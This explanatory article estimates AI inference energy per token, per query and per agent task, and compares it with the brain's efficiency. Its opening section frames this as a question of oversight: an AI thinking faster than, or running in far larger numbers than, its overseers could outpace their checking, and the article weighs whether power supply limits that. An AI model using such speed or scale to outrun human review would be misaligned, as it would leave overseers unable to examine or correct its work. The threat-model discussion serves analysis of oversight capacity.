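# Does the energy cost of AI thinking limit how far an AI can outthink its overseers?

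## What has to be estimated

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run on chips that draw electricity, so they use energy to produce every word. Some authors conclude that the power supply limits how fast, how much and how well machines can think. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) discusses an estimate that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of the power that all of humanity was then using. The brain runs on roughly 10 watts. The paper points out that if energy is a major constraint on cognition, energy figures could be used to test predictions about artificial minds.

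An AI's overseers are the people who check and correct it, and the AI systems they use to do so. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its overseers, or runs as a million copies, could produce plans and code faster than anyone can examine them. The oversight margin is the spare time and checking capacity that overseers have relative to what the AI produces. An electricity shortage would increase this margin if it limited the AI's output, but it could also limit the AI tools that overseers use for checking.

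### Watts, joules and tokens

Power is the rate at which energy is used. One watt is one joule per second, so a watt-hour, the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, is 3,600 joules. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message uses about 0.6 watt-hours, or 2,160 joules, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. By comparison, a 10-watt light bulb uses 3,000 joules in five minutes. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* that a job running at lower power can still use more energy if it takes longer. For example, a job that runs at 500 watts for 10 seconds uses 5,000 joules, while one that runs at 300 watts for 20 seconds uses 6,000.

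Language models read and write text in units called tokens. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and their output tokens include internal reasoning that the user does not see in the answer. Counting tokens therefore gives a rough measure of how much thinking a model does. Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, a figure that Niu and colleagues cite. That is about 1.2 billion a second.

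Each output token takes one forward pass, which computes the next token from all the tokens so far. The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, written when Nvidia's H100 was its latest AI chip, estimates that a pass takes between 100 billion and 1 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP). The newer Epoch AI guide gives about 100 trillion calculations for a whole response. For a 300-token response, that is about 330 billion per token, which is within the blog post's range.

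A stream is one running copy of a model producing one chain of text. Its passes must run one after another because each needs the token before it. A stream's serial speed is the number of tokens it produces per second. At 50 tokens per second, a 10,000-token chain of thought takes 200 seconds, and running other streams on more chips doesn't shorten that time.

What more streams can do is share costs. To compute a token, the chips must read the model's weights (the numbers that training has fixed) from memory. A group of chips usually serves many streams at once, and this set of streams is a batch. One reading of the weights then serves the whole batch, while each stream still needs its own record of the text so far. For the standard kind of model that uses all its weights for every token, Niu and colleagues write the memory traffic as, in essence:

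*bytes per token = (bytes of weights ÷ streams in the batch) + bytes of the stream's own history*

For example, if a model has 14 gigabytes of weights and each stream has half a gigabyte of history, a stream running alone requires reading 14.5 gigabytes per token. In a batch of 28, the streams share the reading of the weights, so the figure drops to 1 gigabyte. Doubling the batch again would halve each stream's share of the weights but not its history, so the savings shrink as the batch grows.

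The energy used per token depends heavily on how busy the server is. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran seven model configurations on a server with eight H100 chips, one request at a time. Each token took between 9.8 and 33 joules, on average 6.6 times as much as when the same server was full, because output fell elevenfold while power fell by only about a third.

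A model first processes the whole input in parallel, a phase called prefill, and then produces the output token by token, which is called decode. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as a short burst at high power and decode as a long run at lower power. Decode usually uses more energy. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) held the input fixed, varied the output, and found that each extra output token added about 1.72 joules, while prefill contributed almost nothing. The split may be different for agents that take in very long inputs.

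Every other estimate depends on energy per token, the joules of electricity used per output token. This figure can mislead in two ways. One is that each request uses a fixed amount of energy however long the answer is, so longer answers spread it over more tokens. Suppose a request uses 100 joules before the first output token and 1 joule for each token after that. An answer of 100 tokens then uses 2 joules per token and an answer of 1,000 tokens only 1.1, though the longer answer uses more than five times as much energy in total. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) warns that energy per token can fall while total energy rises.

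Energy figures can also mislead because they depend on whether the measurement covers the chip, the server or the whole data centre. Yang and Armour compared Nvidia's small GB10 system with a workstation graphics card. The GB10 used 0.61 times the card's energy for the same work when they counted only its graphics processor, but 1.03 times when they counted its whole chip package, which eliminated the apparent saving. For data centres, they cite Google's production measurements, in which total energy was roughly 1.7 times that of the active AI chips.

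### The inequality

These quantities fit together in one line:

**number of streams × tokens per second × joules per token ≤ watts available**

Here "tokens per second" is the serial speed of each stream. Multiplying tokens per second by joules per token gives joules per second, or watts. The right-hand side is the power budget, the watts that a site, company or country has for running AI. The energy ceiling is the most thinking that the power budget allows at a given energy per token.

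This rough estimate assumes a power budget of one gigawatt (a billion watts), which is realistic for a single site. According to Ostrovsky's guide, the first phase of a new Meta data centre, due by early 2028, is expected to have 1.7 gigawatts. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a query to a large model with about 300 tokens of output uses a median of 0.31 watt-hours. That is 3.7 joules per token, including data-centre overhead, or roughly 4. If each stream runs at 50 tokens (about 37 words) per second, it draws 200 watts. The site can then run 5 million streams, producing 250 million tokens per second.

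This is an illustration, not a description of any company's model. The middle half of the estimates by Oviedo and colleagues runs from 0.16 to 0.60 watt-hours per query. Varying only the energy per query across that range changes the answer from about 10 million streams to a little under 3 million. For comparison, Google puts the median text prompt to its Gemini apps at 0.24 watt-hours.

The terms on the left also depend on each other. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, but they slow down every stream in the batch. A faster stream therefore draws more power both because it produces more tokens per second and because each token takes more energy. In Yang and Armour's single-request runs, the server's chips drew 1.7 to 1.9 kilowatts to run one stream at up to 190 tokens per second.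 At that rate a gigawatt could power about 550,000 streams, before counting cooling or the rest of the server, and these models were smaller than those behind the 4-joule figure. The site would get streams nearly four times as fast, but only about a tenth as many.

Power may not be the first resource to run out, either. In one comparison at matched throughput, Yang and Armour put the cost of the hardware at roughly $24,000 to $34,000 and its electricity at $500 to $1,700 a year. Ostrovsky similarly argues that data centre operators who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Energy becomes a limit when electricity can't be delivered in time, for instance because of a slow grid connection. The price of electricity is much less likely to be the limit.

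### Faster, more and better

"Outthinking" someone can mean three things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sets out the distinction. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. In the terms used above, these correspond to serial speed, the number of parallel streams, and the quality of each token.

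An energy ceiling most directly limits the number of streams that can run at once. At a fixed speed and energy per token, halving the power halves the number of streams.

The site's power supply limits the speed of any single stream much less. If the 200-watt stream ran a thousand times faster at the same energy per token, it would draw 200 kilowatts, a five-thousandth of the gigawatt site's supply. The speed therefore depends more on whether any chip can run that fast, and on how much the energy per token would rise if it did. The essay *Brain Efficiency* makes a similar calculation for a brain-like computer, which would draw 10 watts at the brain's own pace of about a kilohertz, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that pace and 10 megawatts at a million times. A large data centre could supply 10 megawatts, but the obstacle is removing the heat, because a brain-sized machine drawing that much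 power would be far hotter than the surface of the sun.

Energy use is linked most loosely to the quality of an AI's answers. On a suite of seven benchmarks, Yang and Armour found that Granite-4.2-30b with its thinking mode on scored 77.6 and used an average of 1,307 watt-hours per benchmark. Gemma-4-26B-A4B with thinking off scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours, about a twenty-seventh as much. Within a single model, more thinking often helps. Switching thinking on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points, though scores fell in 8 of the 44 pairs they tested.

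Something other than energy may also limit the quality of an AI's thinking first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that even the best possible neural network might fall well short of the best intelligence that the same amount of computing could support. The paper also distinguishes a limit on how intelligent an AI can become from a limit on how quickly it can improve. Electricity could plausibly be either. Today's supply limits how much thinking AI can do now, and the pace of building new supply may limit how fast that amount grows.

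### Two opposed claims and the order of work

At one end of the debate, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that energy demands make superintelligence nearly impossible with present computer architectures. At the other end, the writer Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that, with enough money and better hardware, machines can think far faster than people even if they never become much smarter. These claims conflict less directly than they seem to, because the first is mainly about the energy needed for better thinking and the second is about speed. They could both be true if each is read narrowly enough, though they could also both be false.

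The first thing to estimate is how many joules an AI uses for one token, one query and one long task, with the measurement boundary stated each time. The next step is to compare those figures with the energy use of a brain and examine the assumptions behind the claim that a superintelligence would need more power than a country has. We then need the top speed of a single stream and how many joules it uses at that speed. Dividing the available power by the watts per stream gives the number of copies that can run at once, and we have to estimate how long that number would hold as chips improve and utilities build more supply. The last estimate is how much the extra thinking improves the results. We can then compare what the AI can produce with what its overseers can check.

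## Measure the energy of one token, one query and one long task

AI companies publish little about the energy their models use, so outsiders usually calculate it from a server's power draw and output. If a server draws 7,000 watts and produces 3,500 tokens per second across all requests, each token takes 2 joules. The data centre also needs power for cooling and converting electricity. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power used by the whole facility divided by the power used by the computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.2, each token takes 2.4 joules in total.

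**joules per token = (server watts ÷ tokens per second) × PUE**

Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft applied this formula to servers with eight H100 chips. Such a server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, and they assumed a busy one averages about 70% of that. They took the token rates from published benchmarks of fully loaded servers and varied the PUE, mostly between 1.05 and 1.40.

Energy per token depends most on the token rate. Two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, used the same input and output lengths but measured 2,050 and 3,662 tokens per second. At 7.1 kilowatts and a PUE of 1.2, those rates give 4.2 and 2.3 joules per token. The same calculation gives about 1.6 joules for Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra and 8 for DeepSeek-R1, which needs a larger server.

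Oviedo and colleagues combined these three models into a single estimate for large models. They drew 10,000 random combinations of output length, server power and PUE, each with 500 tokens of input. For a standard query of about 300 output tokens, the median estimate was the 0.31 watt-hours given earlier. For a long reasoning query, with a median length of 5,000 tokens, it was 3.91 watt-hours, and the middle half of the results ran from 2.15 to 7.05.

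These medians work out to 3.7 joules per token for the short query and 2.8 for the long one, but the apparent saving is probably not real. The benchmarks stop at about 4,000 output tokens, and the team assumed a constant token rate beyond that point, although real servers slow down as each stream's history grows. They acknowledge that this assumption probably underestimates the energy of very long answers.

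### Small batches and idle chips

In a small batch, fewer streams share each reading of the weights. Each token also accounts for a larger share of the chip's idle power, because a chip draws some power even when it is doing no useful work.

*Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of batch size on an A100, the Nvidia chip generation before the H100. With one request at a time, Mistral-7B used 4.9 joules per token. That is more than the 3.7 joules estimated for models at least 30 times its size on busy servers, even though the Mistral figure covers only the chip. Batches of up to eight requests cut the energy per token by as much as 87%, close to the 87.5% saving if eight requests together used only as much energy as one.

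AI services also keep spare servers running. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% to the energy of a large service to cover these servers, uneven demand through the day and networking. In their calculations, an idle server still draws 2.7 kilowatts, about a quarter of its peak. The figure of 0.31 watt-hours for a single query does not include the added 31%.

### What published figures for a query include

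Google's August 2025 disclosure is the most complete from a large provider. Its figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median prompt covers the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle spare machines and the overhead of the data centre. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, lists this figure beside others that cover different things. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query but did not give a method. The 0.6 watt-hour figure from Ostrovsky's guide also covers part of the model's development.

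| Source | Watt-hours per query | Output tokens | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | 300 (median) | Busy servers and data-centre overhead |
| Google | 0.24 | Unpublished | Servers, idle machines and data-centre overhead |
| Altman | 0.34 | Unpublished | Unstated |
| Ostrovsky | 0.6 | Unstated | Answering the query and a share of development |

The last three figures can't be converted into joules per token without the number of output tokens. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o uses 0.3 watt-hours to produce 500 tokens, or about 2.2 joules per token.

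Bahi finds that 33 estimates for a short chat answer range a hundredfold, from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours. Five estimates for the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large commercial model, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. Their agreement is good evidence that an ordinary chat answer from a large service uses a few tenths of a watt-hour. It is weaker evidence about the energy per token, because the answers may differ in length.

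Four errors are common in comparisons of such figures:

- Mixing boundaries. Google's figure drops from 0.24 to 0.10 watt-hours if it counts only active AI chips. Bahi's standard correction for the missing parts brings the 0.10 back up to just 0.17, because the narrower figure also came from busier machines in more efficient data centres.
- Measuring one request at a time. The AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, tested Llama 3.1 70B without batching. After adjusting for number format, Oviedo and colleagues put its result at 1.01 watt-hours per query, against their own 0.09 for a busy server. For another model, Mixtral 8x22B, the International Energy Agency's estimate was about 1.25 watt-hours and theirs was 0.06. They conclude that estimates of this kind were 4 to 20 times too high.
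- Using old figures. A widely cited estimate from 2023 put a ChatGPT query at about 3 watt-hours. Google reports that the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025.
- Quoting energy "per query" with no length. The standard and long queries that Oviedo and colleagues modelled differ thirteenfold on the same servers.

### What sets the energy of a token

Niu and colleagues express the energy of an output token as a sum:

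*joules per token = a × (gigabytes of weights read per token) + b × (gigabytes of history per token) + P × (seconds of running time per token) + a constant*

The first two quantities are the stream's share of the weights and its own record of the text so far, which are the parts of the memory traffic described earlier. The third is the running time divided by the number of tokens the batch produced in that time. The researchers fit *a*, *b*, *P* and the constant separately for each model and type of chip.

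The formula's average predictions were within 3.73% of the measured energy in every case when tested on batch sizes and history lengths that were not used to fit it. On Nvidia's GB300 chip, the largest error for each of three models was between 0.9% and 2.1%. It rose to between 28% and 35% without the time term, and to between 11% and 29% with only the time term, so memory traffic and running time both matter. The tests covered models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that use all their weights for every token, so the formula may need changes for the largest commercial models.

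Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Chung and colleagues measured 46 models on H100 chips and the newer B200. A Qwen 3 model that uses all of its 32 billion parameters needed 3.56 times as much energy per token as one that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion. Total size also affects energy use, because larger models need more chips to hold their parameters. A Qwen 3 model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters needed more energy per token than the 32-billion model for this reason.

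Longer answers raise the energy of each token as well as the number of tokens. Chung and colleagues ran the 32-billion model on one B200, first in ordinary conversation and then on hard science questions with reasoning switched on:

| | Conversation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Joules per token, batch of 128 | 0.209 | 0.312 |
| Joules per token, largest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 |
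| Joules per response | 95 | 2,192 |

A token of reasoning used 1.5 times as much energy even at the same batch size, because the chip had longer histories to read. Those histories also filled the chip's memory, which kept the batch small and raised the ratio to 2.1. A reasoning response also had 11 times as many tokens, so it used 23 times as much energy in total. These figures include only the chip's energy.

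How much energy a longer history adds depends on the model's design, especially on how it stores text for its attention mechanism, the part that looks back at earlier text. Chkir and colleagues lengthened the input from 128 to 1,800 tokens. Energy per output token rose by 17% to 18% in two models that store a full record for every part of the attention mechanism, but by only 3% to 4% in two models that store a more compact record. The histories of coding agents can be a hundred times longer than these inputs.

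Newer chips usually use less energy per token. At matched limits on delay, Chung and colleagues found that the B200 used less than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The B200's energy use ranged from 82% below the H100's to 53% above it, and the H100 compared best under tight limits on delay. Adding memory can save as much energy as switching to a newer chip. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B loaded, one H100 had room for a batch of only 64. Adding a second H100 raised the maximum batch to 2,048 and cut the lowest energy per token by 68%.

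### From joules per token to watts per stream

At the standard query's 3.7 joules per token, a stream writing 50 tokens per second draws about 190 watts, rounded up to 200 in the earlier gigawatt example. This illustrative figure is for a large model on H100 servers. It is the stream's share of the power used by a server that draws about 8,600 watts, including overhead, and could support 46 such streams.

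The true figure for a particular model could easily be ten times lower or higher:

| Joules per token | Watts at 50 tokens per second | A measurement of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 19 | About 0.4 joules for Qwen 3 235B on four B200 chips, counting only the chips (Chung and colleagues) |
| 3.7 | 190 | Within the range of the server calculations above |
| 37 | 1,900 | Up to 33 joules for one request at a time on eight H100 chips (Yang and Armour) |

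Dividing one median by another is also rough, because the query with the median energy need not have the median length. Dividing averages gives a higher result. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion standard queries use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each, including the 31% for idle machines and networking. A few long answers raise this average well above the median. In the distribution they used, a median of 300 output tokens implies a mean of about 430. The average energy is then about 6 joules per token, so a stream at 50 tokens per second draws about 300 watts. Without the 31%, these figures fall to about 4.6 joules and 230 watts. The 300-watt figure is the better guide to a site's total electricity use.

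### Reading a token and writing one

The figure of 3.7 joules per output token includes the energy used to read the input. This works for short questions, but agents read far more than they write, so the energy they use for reading needs a separate estimate.

Published ratios of the energy used to read a token to the energy used to write one rest on assumptions and disagree. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimates energy from the token counts in coding-agent logs. Bahi's database records Couch's factors as 7 joules for an output token and 1.4 for a new input token, so reading takes a fifth as much energy as writing. The simpler version of the estimator in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) assumes that reading a token takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much energy as writing one, depending on the length of the input.

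The server benchmarks that Oviedo and colleagues collected allow a rough check of how much server time reading a token takes compared with writing one. A server running Llama 3.1 405B needs 0.034 seconds per request, averaged over a full load, when each request has 128 input tokens and 128 output tokens. Lengthening the input to 2,048 tokens raises this to 0.285 seconds, or 0.13 milliseconds for each extra token read. Lengthening the output to 2,048 tokens instead raises it to 0.448 seconds, or 0.22 milliseconds for each extra token written. Reading a token therefore takes about 60% as much server time as writing one. A similar calculation for DeepSeek-R1 gives about a quarter.

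Reading also draws more power than writing, so the energy ratio is probably somewhat higher than the time ratio. A fair guess is that reading a new token on a busy server takes 25% to 100% of the energy of writing one. The ratio should be lower on a lightly loaded server, where writing is much less efficient.

A model uses less energy on text it has already processed. Providers cache the results, so the model doesn't have to process the text again when an agent resends it, though it still has to use the cached results for every new token it writes. Couch estimates that a cached token takes 0.14 joules, a tenth of the energy of an input token processed for the first time, but no provider publishes the real figure.

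### A task that lasts hours

A coding agent calls a model many times while working on one request, and each call sends the conversation so far. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens account for most of the cost of coding tasks, even with caching. Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* that energy per completed task is therefore becoming a more useful measure than energy per query.

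*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The logs covered 42 sessions, 752 tasks and nearly a billion tokens, about 95% of them cached. For every token the agent wrote, it reread about 260. The cached text averaged 70,000 tokens per call in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last tenth.

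The estimated energy depends almost entirely on how much energy is attributed to those cached tokens. EcoLogits, a public calculator that ignores input, gives about 10 kilowatt-hours for the whole ten weeks, or 0.19 per working day. Vartziotis and colleagues extended the *From Tokens to Watt-hours* model to include the energy used to read the cache, and their central estimate was about 250 kilowatt-hours, or 4.9 per working day. Nobody has checked either method against metered energy for such long histories.

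A simple calculation suggests that the higher estimate is too high. The agent wrote about 3.6 million tokens, so 250 kilowatt-hours is about 250 joules per token written. At 50 tokens per second, one stream would draw more than 12 kilowatts. Even after subtracting cooling, that is about the maximum draw of an eight-H100 server, which normally serves many streams at once. Vartziotis and colleagues place their own figures at or towards the high end of the plausible range. The lower estimate is too low, because it counts no energy for the agent's rereading.

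The best available figure for hours of agent work lies between the two. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather used token logs to estimate the energy of his own Claude Code use. His median session used about 0.6 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 0.25 to 1.2, and his average day used 3.0, with a range of 1.2 to 5.9. The ranges come from assuming that a cached token takes between 1% and 25% as much energy as a new one. Couch's estimate for a session, made seven months earlier, was 41 watt-hours, about a fifteenth as much. Hausfather and Couch may have worked in very different ways, and neither could measure the energy directly.

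Three kilowatt-hours is the energy of about 10,000 standard queries. Spread over an eight-hour working day, it averages 375 watts, about twice the draw of the illustrative 190-watt stream. Bahi's database lists 150 watt-hours for a single task given to an agent, with a range of 60 to 290, but the estimate relies on one source.

Small models can do such work with far less energy. *AgentStop* (2026) tested a coding agent on consumer hardware, using a 30-billion-parameter model with 3 billion active parameters. Tasks took up to 8 to 10 minutes and 50 to 60 calls to the model, and the agent used about 3 watt-hours on each failed task. The energy per completed task should include failed attempts, so if an agent uses 150 watt-hours per attempt and succeeds half the time, each completed task takes 300 watt-hours.

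## Compare the efficiency of a brain and a chip

A brain and a chip can be compared by the energy each uses per operation or per finished piece of work, such as a page of text or a working program. Energy per operation is the power each draws, in watts, divided by the number of basic computing steps it performs per second. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. A brain may use very little energy per operation but need so many operations to write a page that a chip can write it using less energy in total.

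### How many FLOP/s a brain is worth

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) instead asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the number.

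He relied most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts signals in the brain. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to one another across junctions called synapses. The simplest calculation multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of spikes per second and the number of operations needed to model one spike arriving at one synapse. The physicist Max Tegmark used 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each and one spike per second. At one operation per arriving spike, that gives 10¹⁵, or a million billion, operations per second. Modeling more detail raises the total. The inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per arriving spike in one estimate and got 10¹⁹.

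Carlsmith found figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible for the brain. He lists nine earlier calculations like Tegmark's, but they give each other little support. They share a basic approach and differ mainly in their counts of synapses and spikes, so a flaw in that approach would make them all wrong.

He gave less weight to the other methods:

- The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a billion calculations per second could do the work of the retina, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, though.
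- The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound. Erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the brain's work needs more FLOP/s than such bounds allow, but he doesn't consider the argument airtight.
- The communication method compares how quickly signals move around a brain and around a computer. The research group AI Impacts used it to get between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, an estimate that Carlsmith had not checked.

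Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

The experts disagreed about how much biological detail a computer would have to copy. Some start with simple models of neurons and add detail only when there is evidence that it matters, while others assume it matters until someone shows otherwise. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulating whole brains, the consensus was between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, far above Carlsmith's range. But emulating a brain may take much more computation than doing the same tasks another way.

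The roundworm *C. elegans* gives one reason to doubt the low estimates. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Counting synapses may therefore miss something important. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he interviewed probably leaned towards low numbers because of how he chose them.

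### Operations per joule

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 20 watts, a brain performs 50 trillion operations per joule. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draws up to 700 watts, which works out to 1.4 trillion operations per joule. On these figures, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as the chip. It would be a third as efficient at 10¹³ FLOP/s and 3,500 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. If the brain used 10 watts, the rougher figure given at the start, all these ratios would double.

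Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, reduces the ratio by an amount that depends on the number format, because chips can do more operations per second when they store each number in fewer bits. The hardware site Wccftech lists 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for one Rubin chip. Nvidia's specification for a rack of 72 chips works out to 17,500 trillion per chip at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits. The table gives the brain's operations per joule as a multiple of each chip's, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and 2 kilowatts for a Rubin chip.

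| Number format | Brain compared with H100 | Brain compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 35 times | 25 times |
| 8-bit | 18 times | 6 times |
| 4-bit | Format not supported | 3 times |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from using less precise numbers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation at 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16-bit. Low precision may be the fairer comparison, since a synapse may not carry 16 bits of information. Bostrom's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power assumed 5 bits per signal. The uncertainty about the brain is much larger than the difference between chips. Across Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain's computing power, the brain is anywhere from a quarter as efficient as Rubin at 16-bit arithmetic to 2,500 times as efficient.

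These ratios overstate the chips' efficiency in practice, because chips that run language models rarely reach their peak speed. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 billion FLOP per output token, two for each parameter. In the server calculations described earlier, it used between 2.3 and 4.2 joules per token, including cooling. That is 190 to 350 billion FLOP per joule, ignoring the work of reading the input. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be roughly 140 to 260 times as efficient as those H100 servers.

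Carlsmith's estimates also leave out memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strength of every synapse in his large brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at each time step instead.

Even if a machine had to store only one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, a much smaller requirement, it would need 100 terabytes of memory. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes, so the machine would need about 350 chips drawing 700 kilowatts, although a single chip could do the arithmetic for four brains. The ratio of 25 would apply only if the machine ran about 1,400 copies at once, all sharing the same stored synapses. If it ran only one copy, it would draw 35,000 times as much power as a brain.

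### The energy of a written page

Comparing the energy a person and a model use for the same task doesn't require a FLOP/s figure for the brain. Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for writing a 500-word page in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*. They assumed that a person writes 300 words an hour, so the page takes 100 minutes. They counted the person's energy use as the average American's home electricity use over that time, 0.85 kilowatt-hours. They estimated that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, would use about 0.02 kilowatt-hours, including data-centre overhead. By this count, the person uses 44 times as much energy.

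The ratio of the person's energy use to the model's varies greatly with the assumptions. For a person in India, who uses much less electricity at home than an American, it fell to 3.4. For an American compared with Gemma-2B, a model small enough to run on a phone, it was 3,500. Counting all the energy an average American uses, including fuel, raised the ratio for Llama from 44 to about 860.

The brain alone would use 33 watt-hours in 100 minutes, 1.7 times the energy used by the model in the main comparison. Nearly all of the 44-fold difference therefore comes from counting a home's electricity as part of the writer's energy use.

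But their figure for the model is probably too high for a busy service today. A 500-word page is about 667 tokens, so 0.02 kilowatt-hours is about 105 joules per token. Yang and Armour measured no more than 33 joules per token, even on a server that handled one request at a time. At the 3.7 joules per token estimated earlier for large models on busy servers, the model uses about 0.7 watt-hours to write the page, and the brain uses 49 times as much. If the model reasons first and produces 5,000 tokens in total, it uses about 3.9 watt-hours, and the brain uses 8.5 times as much.

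A brain can use less energy per operation than a chip but more energy per page, because it performs many more operations. If a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations in 100 minutes of thought, or about 9 × 10¹⁵ for each token of the page. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, roughly 11,000 times fewer. During those 100 minutes, the brain is also seeing, hearing and controlling the body, and the writer may be learning something or changing their mind about what the page should argue.

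In an earlier paper, *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) compared carbon emissions instead of energy. They counted a share of a person's whole annual carbon footprint as the writer's emissions, and found that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per 250-word page. They estimated that ChatGPT emits 2.2 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per query, including 1.84 grams as a share of training. The writer's laptop alone would emit about 27 grams in the time it takes to write the page.

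The result also depends on what the AI replaces. Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023), his university's news site, that AI compares well with a human collaborator but is "a train wreck" compared with a word processor.

### Quality, checking and longer tasks

Neither study measured whether the human's and the model's pages were equally good. Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that the AI's writing was good enough for its purpose. They left revision out of the calculation because human drafts need it too, which is fair only if both drafts need the same amount.

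A person can easily use more energy checking a model's page than the model used to write it. If someone spends 10 minutes correcting the page, their brain uses 3.3 watt-hours, almost five times as much as the model did. The total is then about 4 watt-hours, so the saving compared with a human draft falls from 49-fold to about 8-fold, and it disappears if the checker has to rewrite the whole page.

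For work that takes hours, the model's energy advantage mostly disappears. An expert's brain uses 140 watt-hours in seven hours. If an agent completes the same task in one attempt using 60 to 290 watt-hours, the range in Bahi's database, it uses 0.4 to 2.1 times as much energy as the brain. This comparison is an illustration, because nobody has measured the energy an expert and an agent use to do the same long task to the same standard.

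Other figures for agents support the same conclusion. Earth911, an environmental news site, counted only the emissions from a person's laptop and monitor, which came to about 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide for a 20-hour research project. About 15 agent requests would emit as much on average US power. At the grid average that Ren and colleagues use, each request would take roughly 340 watt-hours, while a brain uses 400 watt-hours in 20 hours. If one request replaced the whole project, it would use slightly less energy than the brain, but 15 requests would use about 13 times as much as the brain.

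Hausfather's average day with Claude Code used an estimated 3 kilowatt-hours, while his own brain would use about 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour day. To match his brain's efficiency, the agent would have to do the work of about 19 people like him. Agents compare less well with the brain than AI that simply writes a page of text, mainly because agents reread long histories many times and sometimes fail.

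### Whose energy to count

The widest differences between published comparisons come from what they count as human energy use. *Per-task energy and water demands of artificial intelligence inference* (2026) puts a US working adult's energy use at 6,666 watts, including 1,563 for driving, 1,553 for flying and 1,200 for the food system. It then divides all the energy the person uses in a week, including nights and weekends, by 40 hours of work, which gives 28 kilowatts, or 1,400 times the power of the brain.

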